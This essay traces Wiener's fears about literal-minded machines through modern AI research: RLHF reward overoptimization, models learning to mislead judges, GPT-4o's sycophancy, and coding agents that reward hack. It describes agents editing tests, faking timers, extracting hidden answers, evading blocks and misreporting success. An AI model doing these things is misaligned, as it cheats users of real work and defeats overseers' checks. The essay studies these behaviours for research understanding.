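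A machine with three weights would also have been much easier to check, because anyone who read the assistant's formula would see a plus sign in front of the cost and know something was wrong. The CoinRun agent is a neural network that learned its own features, and no line in it reads "run right". The researchers had to move coins and remove a wall to learn what it was doing.

### Tests in language models

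An early test suggests that instructions don't always settle what a language model's examples leave open. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, ten examples of working out expressions such as *x* + *y* − 3. Each had exactly two unknowns and included questions about their values before the answer. When given 6 + 2, Gopher responded, "What's 6?" Its instructions were to give the value once all the variables were known, but every example had contained a question. Gopher is an old model and the mistake is harmless, but it shows that this kind of failure does not require reinforcement learning.

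*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (August 2026) is a closer counterpart of CoinRun. It trained models on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always A. Every label was right, just as every coin in CoinRun was worth having, but the models learned to choose that position instead of working out the answer. The shift also appeared on kinds of data outside the training set. As in CoinRun, the researchers created the ambiguity on purpose, so the result does not show how often ordinary training data contains such ambiguity.

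Reading a model's reasoning might expose such a shortcut. The same paper cites a test by Young (2026), who gave reasoning models questions with misleading hints. In 55.4% of the cases where a model followed the hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint but its answer did not. The reverse happened in only 0.5%.

Detecting a wrong goal is harder in agents that work through long tasks, where a small difference between the intended and the learned goal can affect many actions before anyone notices. One approach is to train a model to score each step of another model's work. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review, notes that the evidence for this comes mainly from mathematics, where a checker can judge one step at a time. That evidence does not show that such scoring would catch an agent pursuing the wrong objective, since each step to the right in CoinRun would look sensible by itself.

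*Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) places goal misgeneralization beside cases in which training on a narrow task makes a language model behave badly in general. In deployed models, it is often hard to tell whether the goal misgeneralized or the criterion was wrong to begin with. OpenAI trained InstructGPT on human judgements to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but the model gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suggest that its training may have included few harmful requests, so that "give an informative answer" fitted the examples as well as the intended goal did. However, OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness first during training. If they preferred informative answers even to harmful questions, the model had learned what they rewarded. One of the InstructGPT researchers guessed that the raters had disagreed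 with one another, and Shah and colleagues left the case undecided.

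## Human approval as the criterion: a robot hand, reward models and GPT-4o

Wiener wanted an expert translator to judge a learning machine's output, and in 1964 he expected learning machines with such a human arbiter to have far more uses than purely mechanical ones. The modern counterpart is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which trains a system to produce what people judge to be good. The raters who trained InstructGPT did a version of the translator's job.

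### Teaching a backflip by comparison

A large network may need thousands of hours of practice, and no person could reward every action in it by hand. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, got round this with a *reward model*, a second network that learns to predict people's judgements and supplies the rewards in their place. Three processes run at the same time:

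1. The agent practises, the reward model scores its actions, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to earn higher scores.
2. A person watches pairs of clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better clip in each pair or calls it a tie.
3. The training procedure adjusts the reward model to fit all the choices people have made so far.

The third process needs a formula that connects scores with choices. If *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the total scores that the reward model gives to two clips, then

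probability that a person picks clip 1 = exp(*r*₁) / (exp(*r*₁) + exp(*r*₂))

If the first clip scores 2 and the second scores 1, the formula predicts that people will pick the first 73% of the time. If a person picks the second clip instead, the procedure moves the scores closer together. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for a 10% chance that a person answers at random, because people make mistakes even when one clip is clearly better. The formula takes no account of why people prefer a clip, so anything that reliably wins comparisons earns reward, whether or not the judges meant to reward it.

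With 700 human comparisons per task, agents in simulated robotics tasks did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. Contractors typically spent three to five seconds on a comparison. They were told to pick the clip in which "better things happen" and given a short guide to what counted as better for each robot. On one task, training on their choices worked better than training on choices generated from the true reward, apparently because the contractors had been asked to favour a robot that stood upright. Atari games were harder. Even with 5,500 comparisons, the agent playing Qbert never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing to watch.

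The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, using about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) recounts that they spent two hours writing a reward formula by hand and judged the resulting backflip much less elegant. The robot learned from the comparisons without anyone defining a backflip, so Wiener was right that a critic can teach an aim for which nobody has a formula. The result also counts against his claim that people must spell out their purposes in full, since these judges only had to recognize a better flip.

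### A hand in front of the ball

OpenAI reported a failure of the same method in that post. A robot was supposed to grasp a ball while judges watched through a camera. It learned to put its hand between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grasp to the judges because they could not see depth. The robot tried many positions, and training reinforced the ones that people approved of, so it could learn this without any notion of a camera or a judge.

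OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made it easier for the judges to estimate depth. The task and the learning method stayed the same. Like Wiener's patient with locomotor ataxia, the judges had been missing information.

Christiano and colleagues found a different kind of failure in the game of Pong. When they collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and kept up the same volley indefinitely. The reward model was at fault because it had learned only part of what people wanted. Collecting comparisons throughout training prevents this, because people see the endless volleys and rate them poorly. It would not have prevented the robot hand's false grasp, because people had seen the grasp and approved of it.

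Wiener did not discuss failures like the false grasp. The expert critic he described could read both languages and compare the texts, so he would have been harder to fool than a contractor with a two-second clip. But experts' time is scarce, and even ordinary judges cannot keep up with the training, so engineers use reward models in their place. A system can satisfy any such substitute without satisfying the people it replaces.

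### How quality rises and then falls

To make a chatbot, developers usually start with a network that has learned to continue text, then train it to imitate good answers to questions. The next step is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning trains the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

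*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens when this last step goes too far. Asking people to judge enough answers would have cost too much, so the researchers used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold standard" in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these pairs. They then optimised answers for the smaller models and checked the results with the large one. Below, "true quality" means the large model's score.

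They optimised using reinforcement learning and *best-of-n sampling*, in which the language model writes *n* answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Best-of-n sampling resembles Wiener's idea of a critic who chooses among alternative translations, with a reward model in the critic's place.

To compare different amounts of optimisation, Gao and colleagues measured how far the new behaviour had moved from the original. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the answers the new policy gives, of

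ln (probability of the answer now / probability of the answer originally)

If a policy now always gives an answer that it used to give one time in eight, the divergence is ln 8, or about 2.1. The distance *d* is the square root of the divergence. For best-of-n sampling, the divergence depends only on the number of answers:

*d*² = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

True quality starts at zero by definition and follows one of two curves:

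best-of-n: *R* = *d* (α − β *d*)

reinforcement learning: *R* = *d* (α − β ln *d*)

The constant α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how strongly further optimisation works against it. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, chosen for easy arithmetic, the best-of-n formula becomes *d* − 0.1*d*². Its slope is 1 − 0.2*d*, which reaches zero at *d* = 5:

| Answers to choose from | Distance *d* | True quality |
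|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| 60,000 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| about 200 billion | 5 | 2.5 |
| about 7 × 10⁴³ | 10 | 0 |

Quality peaks at 2.5 and returns to zero when *d* is 10, where the chosen answers are no better than an answer picked at random. Beyond that point they are worse. Nobody could generate enough answers to reach the last two rows, and Gao and colleagues stopped at 60,000. But they still saw quality rise and then fall, so β was larger relative to α than in this example. It was largest for the smallest reward models.

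The reinforcement learning curve falls more gently after its peak than the best-of-n curve does. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, quality under reinforcement learning peaks at about 1.4 when *d* is 2.7 and returns to zero when *d* is 7.4. Quality always returns to zero at twice the peak's distance for best-of-n sampling, and at about 2.7 times that distance for reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to the starting point, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

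Random error in the reward model would not by itself explain why quality falls. Suppose the model's score were the true quality plus random error, with both following a bell curve and varying equally. On average, half of any gain in the score would then be real, so more selection would still bring better answers, although quality would rise more slowly than the score. For quality to fall, the errors must grow as the answers become more unusual. For example, longer answers may be better within the range that the reward model was trained on, so it gives higher scores for length, and the policy then produces answers far longer than any in that range. Gao and colleagues had seen overlong answers of this kind in other experiments.

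They proposed the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it held when they checked it on 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons a reward model hardly did better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters did not over-optimise more than one with 1.2 billion, although they tried only those two sizes. This is some evidence that a more capable system does not always exploit a faulty criterion further.

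Fresh judgements should help too. If developers retrain the reward model *k* times, the formula predicts an extra gain of β*d* ln *k*. At the peak of the reinforcement learning example, four rounds would add about 1.9 to a quality of 1.4. This prediction assumes that the constants stay the same in every round, which nobody had checked, and it cannot hold for very large *k*. It is still a reason to want something like Wiener's refresher course, though he expected the need for human teaching to decline.

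Removing the separate reward model does not avoid the problem. Some newer methods train the language model directly on people's choices, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits those methods. Correcting for the length of answers did not stop the decline and may have made it worse.

The main limitation of Gao and colleagues' experiment is that its gold standard was itself a model of human judgement. Their curves show how far optimisation can drive a reward model away from that standard, but not whether the standard is right. Gao and colleagues give the robot hand's false grasp as an example of what their experiment leaves out.

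### Wrong answers that convince people

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested human judges on questions with known answers. In one task, a 7-billion-parameter model answered a two-choice question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and argued for its choice. The judges could consult the passage and had three minutes to assess the answer. In the other task, a model wrote a short program, and computer science and engineering students had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct. They could run it and try their own examples. For each task, the judges saw 250 questions, answered by the model before and after RLHF. They did not know which version had answered, and they earned more for correct decisions.

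For reading, the researchers trained one reward model on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two chatbots' answers. They trained another on judgements of similar reading tasks. For programming they had too few human judgements, so they rewarded a program for passing two very simple tests, which is roughly how their students checked programs.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Judges' errors, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
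|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% and 48.2% | 46.7% and 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific judgements | 6.0 | 42.9% and 58.5% | 41.0% and 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% and 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

The share of correct answers barely changed in any of the three cases. People approved of more answers because the wrong ones had become more convincing. In the second row, the judges ended up doing worse than chance. The trained models reportedly selected or invented supporting evidence and made consistent arguments for false conclusions. The programs became harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes people usually look for.

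This is better evidence than the robot hand, because Wen and colleagues measured approval and correctness separately, both before and after training. It is also direct evidence against Wiener's remedy, because the models learned to win the critics' approval without getting better at the work. This happened even though the people whose judgements trained the task-specific reward model had no time limit. But the final judges had only minutes, the models were small by present standards, and the programming reward came from tests instead of people. An expert with an afternoon to check the work might well have caught the errors. Wiener's proposal is strongest where the critic can check the work thoroughly, but people need the machine's help least in those cases.

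### GPT-4o in April 2025

The best-known failure of this kind in a public product was much cruder. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using every week. The update made the model markedly more *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them whether or not they were right. In one test that *The User Is Always… a Genius!* credits to Bloomberg, someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations about hunger. Its response included "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew".

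OpenAI published two accounts of what had happened. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, dated 29 April, it wrote that it had relied too much on short-term feedback, which produced answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". Three days later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave more detail. The update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check".

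A made-up example shows how this could happen without anyone choosing flattery. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the primary signal and 4 on users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 5 and 9:

| Weights (primary, ratings) | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 7.2 | 5.8 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 6.0 | 7.0 |

In Wiener's terms, honesty was a preference and not a constraint, so another reward could outweigh it if the primary signal had too little weight. OpenAI did not publish the reward weights, and it described its explanation as an early assessment. It did not report any experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so the thumbs-up signal likely played a part, but this is unproven.

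OpenAI's tests missed the problem for a similar reason. None of the tests it required before release measured sycophancy, although its published guidelines discouraged it. The automatic evaluations generally looked good, and so did the A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new version and liked it. Users' approval is a poor test for sycophancy because a model that has learned to please users will also do well on it.

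Some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though several were more concerned about its tone, and none explicitly named sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and the favourable numbers, and it released the update, which it later called the wrong decision. Of the people involved, the testers were most like Wiener's critic, with experience of the work and a good sense of what the result should be. OpenAI had such people on its staff, as Wiener advised, but gave more weight to the approval of a larger group who knew less about what to look for.

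### Whether correction came too late

The dates allow a check of Wiener's fear that people would understand a machine's mistake only after the damage:

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24–25 April | OpenAI releases the update to all users |
| 27 April | the problem is clear by Sunday, and that night OpenAI changes the model's standing instructions |
| 28 April | OpenAI begins to restore the previous version, which takes about a day |

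OpenAI had time to intervene and could still switch GPT-4o off. It noticed the problem within about three days of the first release and had replaced the model within five. That counts against Wiener's claim, at least for a product that one company runs centrally and can replace for everyone at once. Wiener had written that when people pursue a goal, the feedback normally passes through them, so that "we can turn back before it is too late". OpenAI did roughly this.

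It was late for anyone who had already acted on the model's advice. OpenAI named impulsive actions and emotional reliance among the risks, but neither account gives the number of people harmed. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, mention lawsuits against OpenAI after deaths that people have linked to sycophancy, without tying them to this update. The testers' warning came before the release, so a human decision caused the delay, not the machine's speed. Wiener's remarks on excessive trust in machines fit that decision better, although OpenAI trusted a set of measurements here.

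The quick recovery also depended on the flattery being obvious. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, people missed wrong answers even though they were looking for errors and had money at stake. If an update made a chatbot's mistakes similarly persuasive, its users' ratings might rise and stay high, with no backlash to alert the company.

### Where the flattery comes from

OpenAI's explanation fits a common view that training on human approval causes sycophancy. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) cites a study by Sharma and colleagues, which found that people comparing answers prefer sycophantic ones to correct ones a significant share of the time. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces how such comparisons produce a biased reward, which then makes the trained model more sycophantic.

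A simplified calculation shows the effect. Suppose a user is wrong about something, and a model agrees with him a fraction *p* of the time. The model writes two answers, and training keeps the one with the higher reward. If one agrees and the other does not, the agreeing answer wins 60% of the time. The new fraction is

*p*² + 2*p*(1 − *p*) × 0.6

A model that agrees with a mistaken user half the time will do so 55% of the time after one round of training and 60% after two. But a model that never agrees stays at zero, because training cannot select an answer the model does not produce. How sycophantic a model is after RLHF therefore depends heavily on how sycophantic it was before.

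Yang and colleagues measured it. They took three models whose developers had published a version from each stage of training (SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3) and ran three tests on every version. One test counts how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. Another counts how often it sides with an opinion the user has stated, and the third looks at how readily it validates people who ask for personal advice. Averaged over the three models, the scores were:

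| Test | Text prediction only | After imitating good answers | After preference training | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer | 67.8% | 54.9% | 52.3% | 52.1% |
| Sides with the user's opinion | 71.7% | 85.4% | 88.5% | 92.9% |
| Validates the user | 47.2% | 78.3% | 78.6% | 78.4% |

The models had most of their sycophancy before preference training. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average, and lowered it or left it unchanged in the other five. One of the largest later increases came from a stage meant to reward answers a program can check, after which OLMo 3 sided with users' opinions 93.5% of the time, up from 81.8%.

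These results do not refute OpenAI's account of GPT-4o. The three models learned from fixed pairs of preferred and rejected answers, not from a reward tied to a chat service's thumbs-up button, and they are much smaller than the models behind the leading chatbots. But the results are hard to reconcile with the argument in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* that training on positive preferences inherently produces sycophancy, and that no amount of preference data can remove it. Preference training made SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 less likely to give up a correct answer.

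The percentages are less certain than the comparison between stages. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) criticises the test in the first row for varying the timing and the force of the user's objections together, so nobody can separate their effects. It also cites a finding that the question "are you sure?" alone flips 46% of models' answers on average, and a warning that researchers often let another AI model judge sycophancy without checking whether people would agree. Yang and colleagues used AI judges in all three tests. An error that affects every version equally would not change the order of the stages. But the text-prediction versions needed a different kind of prompt on at least one test, which makes the first column the least reliable.

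Yang and colleagues also looked for the source of sycophancy in the training data. They compared a model's internal activity when it agreed with a user and when it disagreed, and checked that adding or subtracting the difference made the model more or less sycophantic. They then measured how strongly each set of training data produced the same pattern. For all three models, the four highest-scoring datasets contained example answers for the model to imitate. This suggests, but does not prove, that those examples caused the behaviour. A study in *Nature* by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, which *Pander Score* (2026) cites, similarly found that training a model to be warm can make it less accurate and more sycophantic.

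If this is right, sycophancy needs a different diagnosis from the one in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, which describes it as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. That description would make a flattering chatbot similar to the monkey's paw, but a model that learned to flatter from its examples is imitating them rather than pursuing approval. A better way of collecting approval would leave most of the habit in place. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* proposes a correction that stops agreement from increasing during preference training, but the correction is not designed to remove agreement that was there before. Developers would therefore have to take care over the example answers as well as the ratings.

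## Coding agents that pass the tests without doing the task

A coding agent is a language model that works on software by itself. It reads files, writes and runs code, and uses the results to decide what to try next. People usually describe the task in ordinary language and check the work with tests, which are short programs that run the code and compare its output with a correct answer. The agent can therefore pass the tests without doing what the person asked. GenProg did that with its empty list, but it had no request to read. A language model can read the request and, if asked, can usually explain what the person wanted.

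This makes coding agents a good test of what causes literal-mindedness. If machines take wishes literally because they do not understand them, then agents that understand a request should not game its tests, or should at least stop when told to.

### What METR found in 2025

In June 2025 METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, published *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) describes one of its cases, in which models such as OpenAI's o3 misled the scoring by replacing the function that tells a program the time. A scorer that measures speed reads the clock before and after a program runs and subtracts. If the program needs 60 seconds but the agent has slowed the clock to a tenth of its normal speed, the scorer records 6 seconds even though the program is no faster.

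METR also tried asking models to behave. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, reprints the rates of reward hacking under five prompts:

| Addition to the prompt | Runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| none | 80% |
| stick to approaches that the designer probably had in mind | 95% |
| do not cheat | 80% |
| do not reward hack | 70% |
| the result will help Alzheimer's research, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

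All five rates are multiples of 5%, so METR may have run each prompt only twenty times. In that case, 80% and 70% differ by only two runs, and none of the additions clearly changed the rate. The prompt in the second row is the most interesting because it leaves the model to work out what the designer wanted. The 95% rate could mean that the model failed to work this out, as a machine without common sense might, or that it worked it out and ignored the answer. The table doesn't show which happened.

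These runs must have come from a setting where hacking was unusually common. When METR examined GPT-5 on two broader collections of tasks, it found reward hacking in 18 of 789 runs, or 2.3%. *EvilGenie* (2025), which reports that figure, found a rate of 0.7% on its own benchmark tasks when the instructions were unambiguous. It gives METR's error rates as 16.7% of hacks missed and 4.6% of honest runs wrongly flagged. At those rates, a detector would flag 15 of the 18 hacks along with about 35 honest runs, and somebody would have to read them all to count the hacks.

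### Tests that contradict the instructions

To make gaming unmistakable, Zhong and colleagues, of Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, took existing coding tasks and altered the tests to contradict the written instructions. Suppose the instructions ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, but a test requires it to report that 7 is not prime. A program can pass only by violating the instructions, for example by adding a line that gives the wrong answer for 7. The share of tasks an agent passes is therefore its cheating rate, and an agent that never cheats would score zero.

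The researchers altered tests in two ways. A "one-off" change replaces a single expected answer with a wrong one. A "conflicting" change keeps the correct test and adds a copy with a different answer, so the same function must return both 4 and 5 for the same input. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the altered tests. For tasks from SWE-bench, which uses problems from real software projects, the researchers ran the known correct solution and an empty one against the altered tests. They dropped any task that either solution passed, which left 349. Another 103 tasks came from LiveCodeBench, a set of smaller algorithmic problems.

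The agents could read and change the test files, and they could submit up to ten times with feedback on what had failed. Their instructions were not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if they found a flawed one. GPT-5 still cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks, but on only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks, or three tasks. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time, Claude Opus 4.1 50% and o3 49%, and the average for all the models was 38%. More capable models generally cheated more, although the newer Claude models cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7.

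In one crude case, Claude Sonnet 3.7 reversed a test it had been told not to change and added a comment explaining why the new version made more sense. In other cases, models obeyed that instruction literally but still cheated. When a test required one value to equal two different strings, GPT-5 created a type of object that equals every string. In another task, Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote code that counted how often the test had called it and gave a different answer the second time. OpenAI's models used a range of these methods, while at least 79% of the cheating by Claude models consisted of changing the tests.

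An order not to modify tests is a preference in Wiener's sense, because the agent can still break it. Making the files read-only turns the order into a constraint. Zhong and colleagues found that this worked well against Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by editing tests, but it did not stop an agent from writing special cases into its own code. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero but worsened performance on the ordinary tasks. These results fit Wiener's claim about rules, since the agents stayed within the limits that the software enforced but often broke those that were only stated in words.

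### What a change of wording did

The wording mattered a great deal in one setting and only a little in another. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, the researchers compared four prompts, all of which forbade changing the tests:

- Prompt A asked for a function that follows the specification and passes all the tests.
- Prompt B left out the part about passing the tests.
- Prompt C asked the agent to examine the tests critically, and added that a correct program mattered more than passing flawed ones.
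- Prompt D told it to stop if it found a flawed test, explain the flaw, and not bend the code to pass.

GPT-5 and o3 both cheated more than 85% of the time under conditions A and B. Condition D reduced the rate to 33% for o3 and to 1% for GPT-5, whose highest rate had been 92%.

Prompt A asks for two things that cannot both be done, so "cheating" is a harsh word for a model that passed the tests and so obeyed half of the request. Programmers often treat tests as the most exact statement of what they want, and a conscientious newcomer might have done the same. GPT-5's drop to 1% suggests that most of its cheating in this setting came from guessing wrongly, or conveniently, which of the two criteria took priority. Wiener's advice to spell out the purpose was right for that problem.

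It was much less use on the larger SWE-bench tasks:

| Conflicting SWE-bench tasks | GPT-5 | o3 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| looser prompt, similar to B | 66% | – | 55% |
| strict prompt, similar to D | 54% | 49% | 50% |
| strict prompt and a way to quit | 9% | 12% | much smaller effect |

Agents could quit by submitting a phrase that called for human help, which ended the task at once. The strict prompt had already told them to stop when they found a flawed test, but the software made them try again after each failed submission. GPT-5's cheating rate fell by 45 points when it had a working way to quit. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model pursues a passing score above all else, because quitting gives up the score. A tendency to bring a task to some recognised end would explain the drop better, though nobody has tested that explanation.

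Prompt D and the exit worked better than METR's requests not to cheat, perhaps because they told the model what to do instead as well as what to avoid. But the two studies used different tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive.

*ImpossibleBench* does not show how often agents cheat in ordinary work, because an honest agent has no way to get full marks on its tasks. CoastRunners was similar, in that good racing could not match the score from circling. In *ImpossibleBench*, agents cheated more on tasks whose original versions were easy. Zhong and colleagues suggest that an agent needs to understand a complicated program even to cheat at it.

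### GPT-5.6 Sol and the time horizon

By June 2026 gaming had become common enough to spoil a measurement. METR's best-known measure of ability is the 50% time horizon. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR gives a model more than a hundred coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, then estimates the length of task the model completes half the time. Length here means the time a person would need, and eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) warns against reading it as how long the model can keep running.

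The estimate depends on how METR scores a run in which the model cheated. In this invented example, a model makes ten attempts at each of three lengths of task:

| Human time | Honest successes | Cheated | Failures | Success rate if cheating fails | If cheating counts | If cheated runs are dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 9 | 0 | 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 4 hours | 7 | 2 | 1 | 70% | 90% | 88% |
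| 16 hours | 4 | 5 | 1 | 40% | 90% | 80% |

If cheating counts as failure, the success rate falls below 50% between 4 and 16 hours, at around 10. If it counts as success, the rate never falls, and the horizon lies beyond the longest task. Dropping the cheated runs also puts the horizon beyond 16 hours, but only five runs of that length remain to support the estimate.

Much the same happened with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) counts it as cheating when a model raises its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using strategies that the task forbids. By that definition, Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same agent software. The results were:

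| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| counts as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| dropped | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| counts as success | over 270 hours | – |

The upper end of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. The lowest may be too low, since a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly. The highest includes credit for work the model did not do. Based on OpenAI's other benchmark results and the general trend, METR judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

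METR describes two of the tricks. In one task, Sol's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Neither looks like a misunderstanding of the task, because Sol had to work out that a hidden criterion existed, where it was and how to reach it.

OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication. METR understood the review as a check for confidential material and did not change its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. The findings were unflattering to OpenAI, so it is less likely that the review softened them much.

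### Rates in other tests of 2026

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises a broader investigation of internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or went beyond their permitted scope to finish, or to appear to have finished. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. One of METR's test sets, MirrorCode, asks agents to recreate a complex program without seeing its source code. Rogero reports that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack the evaluation in about 80% of attempts at tasks from an early version.

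When developers closed one loophole, agents often turned to another. Rogero reports that when the developers of Alibaba's Qwen models blocked certain actions on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, the agents tried to get around the block with other commands. Wiener expected failsafe devices to help little against dangers that nobody had recognised. The Qwen developers had recognised the danger but still missed some of the routes to it.

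Rogero also cites Cursor, a coding software company, which had an AI auditor review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a harder version of SWE-bench. The auditor judged that in 63% of the successful attempts, the agent had retrieved a known solution instead of deriving it. Whether that is gaming depends on who set the task. A customer with a broken program might be happy with a published fix, but benchmark designers want to know whether the agent can write one itself.

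There is less evidence from everyday use. Transluce, a research organisation, searched real coding sessions for agents that lied about their success or weakened the checks on their work. It found high rates of both, and Rogero puts the severe cases at nearly 2%. He wrote his review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has argued for years that advanced AI is very hard to make safe, so he may have favoured alarming cases. But he also cites SpecBench, where the more capable models did better.

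Agents could pass *ImpossibleBench* only by cheating, but *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted shortcuts in machine-learning tasks that could also be done honestly. In 112 pairs of runs, GPT-5.4 took a shortcut 50.9% of the time in its native agent software and 58.0% of the time in an alternative, OpenCode. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rates in 97 pairs were 71.1% and 67.0%. Both comparisons are uncertain enough that the choice of software may have made no difference. These rates are still not typical of ordinary work, because the shortcuts were planted, but they show that these agents often took shortcuts even when they had an honest alternative.

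### What agents write about their shortcuts

An agent's text is some evidence of whether it has noticed what it is doing. *BAITBENCH* used another AI model to classify what agents had written in 681 runs that two automated judges had labelled as reward hacking. The reported totals imply this breakdown:

| What the agent wrote | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| identified the shortcut and presented it as a success | 291 | 42.7% |
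| questioned whether the method was valid | 113 | 16.6% |
| discussed only overfitting or whether the result would generalise | 225 | 33.0% |
| showed no awareness, or left no usable text | 52 | 7.6% |

In the 113 runs in the second row, the agent correctly objected to its own method and then submitted the result anyway. These runs are the clearest sign of a cause other than misunderstanding. The 291 runs in the first row are harder to interpret, since an agent that calls a shortcut a success may have misjudged the purpose of the task.

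Language models often write out their reasoning before they act, and OpenAI found openly stated plans for hacks there. In one excerpt that Rogero reprints, a model in training wrote, "We can circumvent verify to always return true", where "verify" was the function that checked its work. Rogero also quotes Kunvar Thaman, who found an explicit rationale in 72% of the hacking episodes in his benchmark and thought models often frame exploits as legitimate problem-solving.

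Written reasoning can mislead, as Young's test with misleading hints showed, so experiments that do not depend on it provide stronger evidence. Rogero describes one by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that studies deception in AI systems. The researchers fine-tuned o3 on assumptions about what users and developers want and what the grading program rewards, then observed what it did when the two conflicted. The model strongly favoured what the grading program rewards, and increasingly so as training progressed. This is what we would expect if training gradually teaches a model to act on what the grader rewards while leaving its understanding of people's wishes intact.

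A smaller comparison, *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs*, likewise found that o3 hacked by far the most of five models and often did so even when told not to. It used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the five, as the judge, and small changes to the prompts altered the results considerably.

### Pinker's objection

Some critics have argued that a machine could not be both intelligent and literal-minded in this way. The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker addressed Wiener's stories directly in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*. The essay appeared in *Possible Minds*, a 2019 collection of responses to *The Human Use of Human Beings*. One of his examples is a machine told to maintain the water level behind a dam, which floods a town without regard for the people who drown.

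He calls such scenarios "self-refuting" because they assume that people are brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine, yet foolish enough to give it control of the world without testing it. They also assume that the machine is clever enough to rewire brains, yet makes elementary mistakes about what people meant. He argues that the ability to choose actions that balance conflicting goals is intelligence itself, not an extra that engineers might forget to install, and "so is the ability to interpret the intentions of a language user in context."

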